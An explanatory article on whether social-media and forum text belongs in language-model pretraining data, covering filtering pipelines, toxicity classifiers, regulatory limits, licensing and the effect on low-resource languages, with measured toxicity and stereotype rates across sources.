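# Should social-media and forum text be left out of language-model training data? Bias, toxicity and the cost to low-resource languages

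## What does it mean to leave social-media and forum text out of a training corpus?

A large language model learns to write by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text called a corpus. This first and longest stage of training is called pretraining. Most of the text comes from the public web. Journalists, companies and encyclopedia volunteers wrote much of it. A good part of the rest is user-generated text, which people wrote without an editor while asking for help on forums, chatting on social media or arguing under news articles.

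Some developers leave user-generated text out of training data because, they say, it contains abuse, disparages groups or leans to one political side, and its writers mix languages and ignore standard spelling. Critics reply that posts and comments make up a large part of the digital text in many languages, so a corpus without them may contain too little text for a model to learn those languages. Judging either claim requires knowing how posts are processed between their collection from the web and their use in training.

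### From web crawl to corpus

Most corpora start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. For *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) used 96 of its snapshots, from 2013 to April 2024, to build a corpus covering more than 1,000 languages. They dropped pages whose addresses were on a blocklist of adult sites and extracted the plain text from the rest. Language-identification software gave each document a language label and a confidence score. They then deduplicated the corpus by grouping near-identical documents and keeping one from each group. Next, they removed documents that looked like menus, boilerplate or gibberish, based on signs such as repeated words or the absence of the language's most common words. Finally, they repeated some of the remaining documents up to ten times, favouring those whose number of copies on the web was associated with good quality. The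 process produced five billion documents.

Other teams change the order or add stages. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an English corpus of three trillion tokens and reports how much each stage removed. Language identification and the removal of repeated paragraphs together cut the crawl from 175.1 to 27.7 terabytes. One set of quality rules then marked 15 per cent of the remaining characters for deletion, and a single rule against paragraphs that do not end in punctuation marked 23 per cent. That rule tends to remove casual writing, because many people post without a full stop. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) switched it off for Arabic for this reason. Dolma also has a toxicity filter, which FineWeb2 lacks, to remove rude, hateful or threatening language. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes a Hindi pipeline in which a large language model grades each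 text for toxicity and educational value.

In the last step, mixing, the developer decides how much weight each source gets and which texts the model will see more than once. The *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes weighting sources this way and repeating data that the model's developers consider valuable. A developer can therefore reduce a forum to a tenth of its natural share instead of keeping or dropping all of it.

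### Where the posts enter

Social-media text enters a corpus most visibly through a direct dump from a platform. The Reddit part of Dolma, which Soldaini and colleagues obtained through Pushshift, an archive of Reddit, holds about 377 million posts written between December 2005 and March 2023. It amounts to 89 billion tokens, about 3 per cent of the corpus. This is what remained after they discarded comments shorter than 500 characters, which removed ordinary one-line replies, and comments with fewer than three net votes. They also discarded posts that authors or moderators had deleted and everything from 26,123 banned or adult subreddits (Reddit's topic forums).

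A developer who uses no platform dumps still gets forum text from Common Crawl, which contains a lot of it. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned English sample of 200 billion tokens by type of page. Comment sections and discussion forums made up 8.3 per cent of the tokens, user reviews 1.9 per cent and question-and-answer forums 0.8 per cent. Personal blogs, which also have no editor but usually fall outside the dispute, made up another 22.9 per cent. The true share of comments is probably higher, because they labelled each page by its most prominent format, so a long news article with forty comments beneath it counts as news.

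This share depends partly on choices that don't seem to concern forums, such as which quality filter a developer uses. A quality filter is a classifier that keeps text resembling a chosen reference or meeting some standard. Wettig and colleagues ran two popular ones over the same sample. FineWeb-Edu, which favours educational pages, cut the share of comment sections and forums from 8.3 to 4.4 per cent, so a developer can roughly halve this share without intending to. DCLM-fasttext, whose reference consists mostly of conversations with the model GPT-4, raised it to 12.4 per cent.

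### Dropping the source or dropping the post

Source exclusion leaves out a whole platform or type of site, regardless of what individual posts say. Document filtering scores each text and removes those beyond a set limit. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports on language models and identifies eight strategies for keeping harmful content out of a corpus, several of which are forms of either source exclusion or document filtering. BERT's developers chose only Wikipedia and a collection of books for their early language model, and Falcon's developers blocked a list of web addresses. Word lists, toxicity classifiers and quality filters are instead applied to the text itself. OpenWebText, a popular corpus, is harder to classify because it consists of pages that Reddit users linked to and at least three users upvoted. It relies on Reddit users'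 judgement but contains the linked pages rather than the discussion about them.

Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts, of which 40 are abusive. Source exclusion removes all 1,000, including 24 harmless posts for every abusive one. The results of document filtering depend on how well the classifier works and how strict the developer makes it. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

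| Rule | Posts removed | Harmless posts lost | Abusive posts left | Abusive share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the forum | 1,000 | 960 | 0 | – |
| Lenient filter | 50 | 20 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Strict filter | 188 | 150 | 2 | 0.2% |

The strict filter lets two abusive posts through and keeps 810 harmless ones. Experiments are needed to determine whether those two posts affect the model enough to matter.

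The table assumes that the filter handles one post at a time, but crawled forums usually arrive as pages, each containing a whole thread. Suppose the 1,000 posts sit in 50 threads of 20, and the filter removes any page with an abusive post. If the 40 abusive posts are spread over 40 threads, even a perfect classifier removes 800 posts, 760 of them harmless, which is close to excluding the whole source. If the same 40 posts fill two threads, it removes only those two. Real tools differ in how much they remove. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2024) explains that the filter for C4, an older and much-used web corpus, removes any page containing a word on its list. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) similarly counts a document as toxic if it contains one toxic sentence. Dolma's filter deletes only the offending sentence.

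Excluding a source is easy when it comes as a platform dump, because the developer can leave it undownloaded. Excluding sources from Common Crawl requires a list of addresses, which will catch the big platforms but miss many small forums. Wettig and colleagues counted 14.7 million web domains with 1,000 documents or fewer in their sample, compared with 18,500 that had more.

### How a score becomes a deletion

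A toxicity classifier is a small trained model. People label thousands of comments as toxic or not, the classifier learns which wording goes with which label, and it then scores new text from 0 to 1. The best-known is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service will end on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Its definition will remain in use, because developers have trained replacements on Jigsaw's labelled comments. Dolma's classifiers were trained on that data, and so was the one in *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), whose developers used 320,000 labelled examples and aimed to match Perspective's behaviour.

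The filter removes posts that score above a chosen threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter. At 0.7, a post that scores 0.72 is removed and one that scores 0.68 is kept. Longpre and colleagues tried five thresholds, from 0.95 down to 0.3. Soldaini and colleagues compared two on Dolma's web text. A threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5 and 7.3 per cent of the text, and 0.0004 removed between 29.1 and 34.9 per cent. Most sentences in their data scored close to 0 or close to 1, so the lower threshold also removed text that scored only slightly above 0. Models did somewhat better on standard benchmarks with the stricter filter, but the team chose the lenient one because the stricter one would have left them with too few tokens.

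*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, argues that a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70 per cent of readers would object, or measure how bad the insult is. Jigsaw scaled the scores against a test set in which half the comments were toxic, a far higher proportion than in any real corpus. The classifier also sees only the text, without the speaker, the target or the conversation, so the same words get the same score whether they are a joke between friends or a threat to a stranger. The score for a given text can also change, because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every update. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way.

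What a filter removes also depends on the language. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. At almost any usual threshold, the filter deletes the English and keeps the Hindi. Perspective covers 18 languages, including Hindi but none that originated in sub-Saharan Africa, so developers working in Amharic or Yoruba have no scores to filter by.

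### Abuse, bias and mixed language

The case against user-generated text bundles together three complaints, and they call for different remedies.

Abuse is a property of single posts, which makes it the natural target of a filter. But the usual filters are imprecise because they score toxicity, which covers rudeness in general, while hate speech attacks people for characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. A driver's swearing at traffic counts as toxic. A polite paragraph arguing that some minority should lose the vote is hate speech to most readers, but it may well get a low toxicity score. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective, a toxicity classifier, systematically misses hate that depends on background knowledge.

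Bias is a systematic lean in the corpus as a whole. Stranisci and Hardmeier distinguish two forms of bias against groups: representational harm, where texts portray a group negatively, and allocative harm, where the group hardly appears at all. (Elsewhere, "allocative harm" more often means an unfair distribution of things like jobs and loans.) Deleting every hostile post about a minority may reduce the first harm but worsen the second, since it also removes some of the texts that mention the minority. Bias can also be political, when texts on disputed questions favour one side and the model picks up the preference. A toxicity filter is the wrong tool for this, because a thousand polite posts for the same party would pass any threshold and still tilt the corpus.

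The last complaint is about mixed or non-standard language. Code-switching is the use of two or more languages within one conversation, text or sentence, as when a Hindi speaker types "kal meeting hai, don't be late" ("there's a meeting tomorrow, don't be late"). Such a sentence is harmless, and the objection to it is technical. Corpus tools expect one language per document, and the developer may not want the model to mix languages unasked.

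Mixed text can disappear without any decision about forums, at the stage of language identification. When a document is half Hindi and half English, the software tends to be less sure of its label, and many pipelines delete documents below a fixed confidence: 0.7 in the multilingual corpus mC4 and 0.5 in CC-100. Penedo and colleagues set a separate threshold for each language instead, by the formula

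max{0.3, min{0.9, median − standard deviation}},

where the median and standard deviation describe the confidence scores of all documents with that label. If the median is 0.95 and the standard deviation 0.10, the threshold is 0.85. If they are 0.60 and 0.35, the subtraction gives 0.25 and the floor lifts it to 0.3. The method is kinder to languages that the software recognises poorly, though it still treats low confidence as a fault in the document.

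### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little digital text, however many people speak it. The cutoff is a convention. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) bases it on the number of words in FineWeb2, classing a language with between 5 million and 2 billion words as low-resource and one with 5 million or fewer as extremely low-resource. By this measure, Icelandic (1.7 billion words), Swahili (570 million) and Amharic (240 million) are low-resource. Dolma contains about 2.3 trillion words of English, nearly 10,000 times the Amharic figure. Token counts are higher than word counts. Dolma's English has roughly 1.3 tokens per word, and the ratio is often higher for languages that the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, wasn't designed for.

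The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much web text it has. FineWeb2 has 6.6 billion words of Estonian, which about a million people speak, and 6.2 billion of Bengali, which well over 200 million speak, or some 6,000 words per Estonian speaker and fewer than 30 per Bengali speaker. Zamir and colleagues make the same point with Icelandic, which has a strong web presence for its size, and with Saraiki and Kituba, which have millions of speakers and very little text.

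A language accumulates text when institutions write in it. Estonian ministries, courts, newspapers and universities write in Estonian and publish online. In Malawi, English is an official language, although fewer than 4 per cent of the population speak it, according to Zamir and colleagues. People use Chichewa and other local languages in daily life, but a report that a Malawian ministry writes in English adds no Chichewa text. Many of the smallest languages are also mainly spoken rather than written.

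Language-identification software lowers the count further. If it has no label for a language, pages in that language are lost or labelled as a similar language. Existing labels may also be unreliable. For Swahili, Penedo and colleagues got the best models with a confidence threshold of about 0.3, which discarded almost 65 per cent of the documents labelled Swahili. Much of the discarded text was presumably not Swahili, but a forum thread that mixes Swahili and English is likely to fall near the cut-off.

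## Who leaves this text out, who keeps it, and for what reasons?

Developers who leave out user-generated text tend to give their reasons in a sentence or two. Put together, those reasons make an argument with four premises:

1. Models reproduce what they read.
2. Social media and forums hold more abuse and more slant than other sources.
3. Nobody can reliably pick out the bad posts one by one.
4. Enough other text remains.

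People expect models to reproduce patterns in their training text because models learn to predict the next token. If an insult often follows the name of an ethnic group in the corpus, the insult becomes a likely continuation of that name, just as "Paris" becomes a likely continuation of "the capital of France is". *BanglaNLG and BanglaT5* (2022), which introduces a language model for Bangla, cites Luccioni and Viviano to warn that even a little unwanted text "could lead to potentially dangerous biases in generated text".

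The main reason to expect more abuse and slant in forums than in other sources is that forums are edited less. Newspapers have editors, reputations to protect and publishers whom people can sue, while forums have at most moderators, who usually read posts only after they appear. A few very active users can also write much of a forum, which may slant it toward their views. Every large source contains some abuse, so dropping a forum helps only if its replacement contains less.

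Toxic posts are hardest to filter out in languages that lack labelled examples for training a classifier. Ukrainian has tens of millions of speakers, but Dementieva, Khylenko and colleagues (2024) knew of no labelled toxicity corpus for it before they made the one described in *Toxicity Classification in Ukrainian*. *BanglaBERT* (2021), which describes an earlier Bangla model, reports many offensive texts in two large web corpora, OSCAR and CCNet, and judges the corpora "infeasible to clean thoroughly".

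A smaller amount of text could still be enough without social-media and forum posts, because edited text may teach a model more per page. *PashtoCorp* (2026) describes a corpus of 1.25 billion words of Pashto, mainly from news and web crawls. Its developers recommend collecting some encyclopedia and book texts early, which they consider more effective per document than adding more web-crawled text.

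If filters worked well, a developer could delete the abusive posts and keep the rest, so even accurate claims about a platform's abuse would not justify dropping all of it. If too little other text in a language remained, excluding the platform might still make a model politer, but the developer would have to weigh that against the model writing the language badly.

### A Dutch corpus without Reddit

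The research organisation TNO and two partners are building GPT-NL, a Dutch language model funded by the Ministry of Economic Affairs. In *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) describe the part of the model's training data that they could publish: 36.4 billion tokens of Dutch, 207 billion of English, about 48 billion of mostly German and Danish, and 232 billion of computer code. They included a collection if it was useful, its licence allowed both commercial and non-commercial use, and it did not contain a large amount of harmful and biased data.

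Van Oort and colleagues applied a strict licence rule because courts have not settled whether a language model counts as a derivative work of its training text, as a translation is of a novel. Assuming that it might, they rejected text under Creative Commons licences (standard public licences for sharing one's work) that forbid derivatives or commercial use. They also rejected text under share-alike licences, which might oblige them to release the model on the same terms. This excluded Wikipedia, so they generated sentences from Wikidata, a free database of facts, and had a language model rewrite them to sound less repetitive.

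The GPT-NL team applied the harm rule to Reddit by name. They write that without thorough filtering, Reddit and even Common Crawl in general "may also be rich with discriminatory, offensive or outdated opinions". They hope to reduce bias and offence by choosing mostly curated and moderated content. In this passage they cite no measurement of Reddit's text and don't say whether a well-filtered Reddit would have been acceptable. The licence rule would probably have excluded Reddit anyway, since ordinary posts carry no open licence and nobody could collect written consent from all their writers. GPT-NL is therefore weak evidence that worry about bias alone leads a developer to drop a platform.

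Public bodies wrote most of the Dutch text that the corpus does contain:

| Source of the Dutch text | Billion tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal council documents | 14.1 | 39% |
| YouTube transcripts, machine-translated into Dutch | 6.2 | 17% |
| Government announcements and other government documents | 5.4 | 15% |
| Royal Library and archives | 4.1 | 11% |
| Court rulings | 2.3 | 6% |
| Parliamentary documents | 1.3 | 4% |
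| Sentences generated from Wikidata | 1.3 | 4% |
| Everything else | 1.7 | 5% |

The total overstates how much distinct text there is. Van Oort and colleagues did not deduplicate across collections, so a council document may appear in more than one of them, and the court rulings repeat the same section titles and stock phrases. The corpus has no Reddit text but, oddly, does include YouTube transcripts. Van Oort and colleagues took English and Spanish transcripts from an openly licensed collection, partly because so many different people had made the videos, and machine-translated them into Dutch. About a sixth of the Dutch text therefore originated on a social-media platform.

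The team also made exceptions to the harm rule. It kept the archival collections, whose texts are at least a hundred years old and contain "a lot of harmful content", for their historical context about Dutch culture, although nobody had shown that they were cleaner than Reddit. The team also had milder tools than exclusion. A filter removes harmful language from every collection, and a risk analysis then helps decide how often the model will see the text, with risky collections generally repeated less. The team could have treated Reddit the same way if the licence had allowed it.

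The project also covered Frisian, which many people in the north of the Netherlands speak. The project and its partners searched seven Common Crawl snapshots for pages with a Creative Commons licence and found 197 million Frisian tokens, before deduplication. For the corpus, van Oort and colleagues kept only websites whose licence they had checked by hand, which left 37 million words of this web text in total. Their published breakdown has columns for Dutch, English and everything else, so it does not show how much Frisian was kept. The language filter for Dutch tends to score dialects as less Dutch, and they adjusted the thresholds for each collection after reading examples near the cut-off.

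The project added German and Danish text because Dutch resources were limited. It also obtained about 25 billion more Dutch tokens through agreements with news publishers and other partners, partly because the public corpus has little recent information about the world. Developers working in a language without a national consortium of news publishers do not have the second option.

### Reasons given for smaller languages

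Developers of corpora for South Asian languages also worry about offensive text, but more in uncontrolled web crawls than in social media. In *Towards Leaving No Indic Language Behind*, Doddapaneni, Aralikatte and colleagues (2022) built a corpus of 23 South Asian languages and Indian English, using mainly news to get a "clean and diverse corpus". Annotators visited the candidate websites and rejected 1 to 33 per cent of them, depending on the language. A blocklist of offensive words then cut the corpus from 23.1 billion tokens to its final 20.9 billion.

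The blocklist removed almost a tenth of a corpus that was mostly news and came from websites that people had already approved. *BanglaByT5* (2025) describes a Bangla model trained on literature and an earlier version of the same news corpus, and states that such sources leave "minimal chances" of offensive statements. Either the approved websites carried a good deal of offensive text, in which case that claim is too optimistic about news, or the blocklist removed a good deal of harmless text and is a poor way to check the claim.

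*Pretraining Language Models Using Translationese* (2024) comes closest to excluding social media outright. When its developers crawled the web for Indian languages, they skipped addresses that contained offensive text or social-media links. They give no separate reason for avoiding social media. They then merged their crawl with OSCAR and parts of mC4, both general web corpora, which probably brought some forum pages back in.

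The BanglaBERT team, which had rejected OSCAR and CCNet, had too little Bangla text to be selective about genre. In July 2021 the whole Bangla Wikipedia was 650 megabytes, about a hundredth the size of the English one. The team chose 110 Bangla websites by popularity and by inspecting each one, and its list includes social media and forums as well as news, blogs, e-books and encyclopedias. The BanglaT5 team then trained on this corpus, despite worrying about the effect of small amounts of unwanted text. Both teams accepted sources that someone had inspected, even if no editor had reviewed the text.

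### Developers who keep it

Most developers who keep user-generated text want informal language, which edited sources lack. *Sinhala Language Corpora and Stopwords from a Decade of Sri Lankan Facebook* (2020) makes this case for Sinhala. Existing material came from newspapers, textbooks, Wikipedia, fiction and similar sources, all of which require some degree of formal Sinhala. Facebook pages from 2010 to 2020 supplied about 29 million words of everyday writing, including text that mixes the three languages used in Sri Lanka. A second version of the corpus, limited to Sinhala text from 420 of the pages, has 5.4 million words.

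Slovene developers with a similar aim combined fiction, newspapers and academic writing with blogs, forum conversations, comments under news articles and Wikipedia discussion pages for *Sequence to sequence pretraining for a less-resourced Slovenian language* (2022). They left out tweets only because they would have had to download each one from Twitter, which limited the download speed. Someone who saw only the list of sources might think they had left tweets out because of their content.

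In *On the Path to Make Ukrainian a High-Resource Language*, Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl (2025) describe Kobza, a Ukrainian corpus of nearly 60 billion tokens that they built for both variety and volume. One of the datasets they merged combines 16 million news articles with over 6.5 million posts from Telegram, a messaging service with public channels. They value it for its mix of formal and informal writing, but it makes up only 3 per cent of the tokens after deduplication, while 92 per cent come from three general web corpora. Another dataset includes a section of social-media text. They removed duplicates from the merged text but added no filter for abuse. They note that the quality filters behind the web corpora were not always tuned for Ukrainian, so some low-quality text may remain.

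*Testimole-Conversational* (2026) presents a collection of 30 billion words of Italian forum text from 1996 to 2024, roughly as much text as the whole Dutch part of the public GPT-NL corpus. Its creators deliberately left offensive language in, since researchers may want to study hate speech and how it has changed. They warn that anyone who trains a model on such language should consider what the model is for. Developers must therefore choose between filtering and excluding the text themselves, but they at least have the complete text to work with. Soldaini and colleagues included Reddit posts in Dolma after filtering them by length, votes and subreddit.

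### A five per cent limit in China

Providers of generative AI have less choice in China, where a national standard limits how much "illegal and unhealthy" content a source may contain. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025, a provider must check a random sample before collecting data from a source, and may not collect it if more than 5 per cent is such content. The provider must check another sample after collection, and may not use the source for training if that sample exceeds 5 per cent. The same limit already appeared in the February 2024 technical document on which the standard builds, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, in the AGORA archive.

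"Illegal and unhealthy" covers far more than abuse. The standard lists 29 risks, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, ethnic hatred, pornography, infringement of copyright and privacy, and discrimination by sex, age or region. A forum with no insults could therefore fail because its users post song lyrics or other people's phone numbers.

The imaginary forum from the previous section has 40 abusive posts in 1,000. If nothing else in it counts as illegal or unhealthy, it is below the limit at 4 per cent, and a developer may collect it. With 60 abusive posts it would be above the limit, and the developer could not collect the other 940 either. Chance also affects whether a forum passes, because the rule sets no minimum sample size. If an assessor checks 100 random posts from the 4 per cent forum, six or more will be abusive about one time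 in five, and the forum will fail. With a sample of 1,000, it will fail about one time in twenty.

The result also depends on whether the source is defined as a domain name, a data provider or an open dataset, all of which the standard allows. If 8 per cent of a forum's text is bad, the forum fails when assessed as a domain. But if the forum makes up a tenth of a larger dataset that is otherwise clean, only 0.8 per cent of that dataset is bad, and the whole dataset passes.

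Providers must still filter everything from the sources that pass. When assessors then check at least 4,000 items by hand, at least 96 per cent should be acceptable. Combining filtering with a limit on sources makes some sense if filters work but miss a fixed share of bad text. A filter that removes nine in ten bad posts, and nothing else, leaves about 0.5 per cent bad text in a source that started at 5 per cent, and about 4 per cent in one that started at 30 per cent. This rule is more moderate than the premise that nobody can reliably pick out the bad posts, because it excludes a platform only when filtering would leave too much bad text behind.

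The rule makes no exception for languages with few sources, even though the same standard asks for several sources in each language. It is uncertain how strictly the rule binds in practice. The catalogue entry for the standard, *GB/T 45654-2025*, classes it as "Recommended", but the drafters meant it to support the filing and registration of AI services. Its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology question how far anyone can enforce its stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

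### Copyright, access and privacy

A developer may have to leave out a forum before considering bias. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil model whose developers stopped reviewing sources individually and instead admitted only datasets published under an open licence on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. This rule excluded blogs, electronic editions and scanned books that the team had collected itself, regardless of their content. After measuring the loss, the team restored the readable part, about 0.9 billion tokens.

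Licence rules can also conflict. The Tamil team checked the dataset's licence but not how its publisher had obtained the text, while Van Oort and colleagues required permission from the copyright holder. If someone scrapes a forum and uploads the posts under an open licence, the Tamil team's rule would allow the dataset and Van Oort and colleagues' rule would exclude it.

An exception in European copyright law lets developers copy public web pages for text and data mining unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable way. Many sites opt out with robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers should not access, and Common Crawl respects it. But owners can use other methods, and van Oort and colleagues know of no crawler that recognises them all with an acceptable error rate, so they did not rely on Common Crawl's own checks. The Chinese standard also forbids collecting text that a site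 has closed to crawlers through robots.txt or other technical means.

The large platforms have closed much of their text to outsiders. *Think Outside the Data* (2025), a study of content moderation in low-resource languages, reports that Meta, X and Reddit had blocked scrapers and restricted access through their APIs, the interfaces that let outside programs request data. Meta had also shut down CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow public posts, and TikTok offered its research interface only in the United States and Europe. People who worked inside technology companies told the researchers that they could get user data easily. A university team working on Quechua or a Bantu language may therefore have to leave these platforms out, while a company that owns one can choose whether to use its text, subject to privacy law and its own terms.

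According to Soldaini and colleagues' summary of the documentation for Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, the developers left out Meta user data and certain websites known to hold a lot of personal information. They appear not to have filtered the rest of the web text for toxicity, preferring to deal with toxic output at a later stage of training, so toxicity is unlikely to be why they left out the user data.

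Privacy is a problem even when a post is public and its writer has agreed to its use, because people write about their relatives, colleagues and neighbours. The Chinese standard requires consent from the people whose personal information appears in training data, or another legal basis, and separate consent for sensitive information such as medical details. A forum with thousands of members can hardly collect all this consent, but software can remove some of the personal information. Van Oort and colleagues replaced personal details automatically and checked 100 documents by hand. They found no missed details, though the software had replaced some harmless text, and they acknowledge that such a small sample cannot rule out misses elsewhere.

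Filtering out abusive posts doesn't give a developer the right to use the rest, because copyright and platform terms usually apply to harmless posts too. A paid licence would give that right, but it wouldn't make the posts any less abusive or slanted. The Chinese standard therefore treats permission and content separately, requiring a provider that buys training data to have a valid contract and to review the seller's assurances about the data's source, quality and safety.

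## How much abuse and political slant does this text carry, compared with other sources?

To test whether social media and forums contain more abuse and political slant than other sources, researchers need to compare them, ideally by scoring posts, news articles and books with the same tool and in pieces of the same length. More often, they have measured one corpus at a time, usually one from the open web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, which excludes much of social media. Rates of abuse and slant measured in web crawls therefore apply better to open forums and comment sections than to Facebook groups.

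### Abuse in pages shared on Reddit

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, audited two English corpora of pages that Reddit users linked to, each with about eight million documents. OpenAI collected WebText to train its 2019 model GPT-2, and OpenWebText is an imitation of it. The team scored the documents with Perspective API and counted those scoring 0.5 or more as toxic, which came to 2.1 per cent of OpenWebText and 4.3 per cent of WebText. Three of the researchers also judged 100 OpenWebText documents and agreed with the classifier 88 per cent of the time. Earlier research that they cite put the share of abusive content online at between 0.1 and 3 per cent, so pages that Reddit users share seem to be about as toxic as the web in general, or slightly more.

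OpenAI excluded links from a list of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive subreddits, yet its corpus has twice the toxicity rate of OpenWebText, the imitation. The blocklist may still have helped, because the two corpora cover different periods and share only about 29 per cent of their documents. The ranking also depends on what a developer counts as abuse. Perspective scores identity-based attacks and threats separately, and OpenWebText has more of both, with identity-based attacks in 5.5 per cent of documents against 5.0 per cent in OpenAI's corpus, and threats in 5.5 per cent against 4.2.

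Gehman and colleagues then used public Reddit archives to trace where users had shared the pages. At least 212,000 OpenWebText documents, or 3 per cent, came from links on subreddits that Reddit later banned or quarantined (restricted access to). These documents were more often toxic than the rest. GPT-2's training data included at least 40,000 documents shared on the quarantined r/The_Donald and 4,000 shared on the banned r/WhiteRights.

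Removing every document from banned and quarantined subreddits would probably leave most of OpenWebText's toxic documents in place. Roughly 170,000 of its documents, or 2.1 per cent, are toxic. If one in five of the 212,000 documents from those subreddits were toxic, which is a guess, removing them would eliminate about 42,000 toxic documents, or a quarter of the total.

The audit also covers news, because nearly all of the most common sites in OpenWebText are news sites. Gehman and colleagues checked the sites against reliability ratings and found that less reliable ones tended to have a larger share of toxic articles (the correlation between reliability and toxic share was −0.35). Of the rated news documents that appear in both corpora, at least 12 per cent came from sites with low or mixed reliability. A developer who replaces forum posts with news may therefore get quite different amounts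 of abuse depending on the outlets.

Neither corpus contains Reddit discussions, so the audit is evidence only about which links Reddit users prefer. Their posts could be much ruder than the articles they discuss.

### Abuse in books and old newspapers

Gehman and colleagues also took 100,000 random sentences from BooksCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 English books on which OpenAI had trained GPT-1. Perspective scored 9.1 per cent of them as toxic. The two examples they print are from fiction. In the first, a character screams insults at another, and the second describes a rapist's expression. Longpre and colleagues also found that books score high on toxicity.

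The toxicity figures for books and OpenWebText are not directly comparable, because one is a share of sentences and the other a share of documents, so they don't show that books are four times as toxic. Suppose that each sentence on a web page independently has a 2 per cent chance of being toxic. If one toxic sentence makes the whole page toxic, a page of 20 sentences will count as toxic about one time in three. If the classifier instead scores the page as a whole, 19 harmless sentences may outweigh one toxic sentence, and the page will not count as toxic. The same text can therefore have a toxicity rate of 2 per cent, 33 per cent or close to zero, depending on the unit and how it is scored.

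Older books and newspapers contain a different kind of hostility. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) examined 13 collections of public-domain text in nine languages, most of it from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They avoided the usual classifiers, which are trained on modern web text and misjudge old material. One they tried gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters and was sensitive to words such as "army" and "fear". Instead, they had Meta's language model Llama 3.1 score two million samples from 0 to 3 on each of five problems: bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability, and violence or abuse. A score of 1 means the text implies a prejudice without stating it, while a 3 means it openly promotes hatred of a group or calls for violence.

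Between 0 and 3 per cent of the texts scored 3, depending on the collection and the problem. Violence had the highest rates, partly because the model flagged almost any description of a violent event. For the other four problems, generally fewer than 5 per cent of texts scored above 0. These rates are rough because human readers rated only 15 passages as a baseline for the model's judgements.

| Text | What the researchers counted | Share |
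|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText (pages linked from Reddit) | Documents with a Perspective score of 0.5 or more | 2.1% |
| WebText (pages linked from Reddit) | Documents with a Perspective score of 0.5 or more | 4.3% |
| BooksCorpus | Sentences with a Perspective score of 0.5 or more | 9.1% |
| Public-domain books and newspapers | Texts with the top severity score for a given problem | 0–3% |

These numbers can't be used to rank the sources, but they are evidence against the assumption that edited text is clean. A book editor has no reason to delete a villain's insults, and an editor in 1850 would have printed opinions about race that a forum moderator would remove today. Text must also be more toxic to get the top score that Arnett and colleagues used than to get 0.5 from Perspective, which ordinary rudeness can reach. A small percentage of open hatred in old newspapers may be worse for a model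 than the same percentage of swearing.

This affects developers who replace forum text with archives. The GPT-NL team's choice to keep its old archives and leave out Reddit could still be right if Reddit posts are more abusive, or if insults aimed at living people do more harm than dated prejudice.

### Stereotypes in Indonesian web crawl, Wikipedia and news

Toxicity scores mostly miss politely worded stereotypes. One way to detect them is to train the same small model on different sources and compare the results. Hanif, Azmi and colleagues (2026) did this for Indonesian in *IndoBias*. They wrote 544 pairs of sentences that differ in only one word or phrase, with one sentence repeating a common stereotype and the other contradicting it. In one pair, one sentence says that Sundanese people, Indonesia's second-largest ethnic group, are known in daily life as friendly, and the other says they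 are known as stiff. Five native speakers checked the pairs, and the team kept those in which at least three recognised the stereotype.

The test uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a sentence is according to the model. Lower perplexity means that the model rates the sentence as more likely. The score is

number of pairs with perplexity(stereotype) < perplexity(contradiction), divided by 544.

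A model with no preference would score 0.5, and one that always rated the stereotype more likely would score 1. The score only counts pairs, so a faint preference weighs as much as a strong one. It also treats flattering stereotypes the same as insulting ones.

Hanif and colleagues trained models from scratch for 500,000 steps, each on a different source. The model trained on CC-100, a cleaned web crawl, scored 0.585, compared with 0.555 for the Wikipedia model and 0.546 for the model trained on articles from the news site Liputan6. They attribute the difference to the lack of human review of web-crawled text.

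Of the 544 pairs, the web-crawl model favoured the stereotype in 318, the Wikipedia model in 302 and the news model in 297. If the pairs are treated as a random sample, each score has a margin of error of about 0.04 in either direction, roughly as large as the biggest gap, which is 21 pairs. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because all three models saw the same pairs, but with one training run per source the order could still be due to chance. It is clearer that the edited sources also produced a preference for stereotypes. The news model's score exceeds 0.5 by a little more than half as much as the web-crawl model's does.

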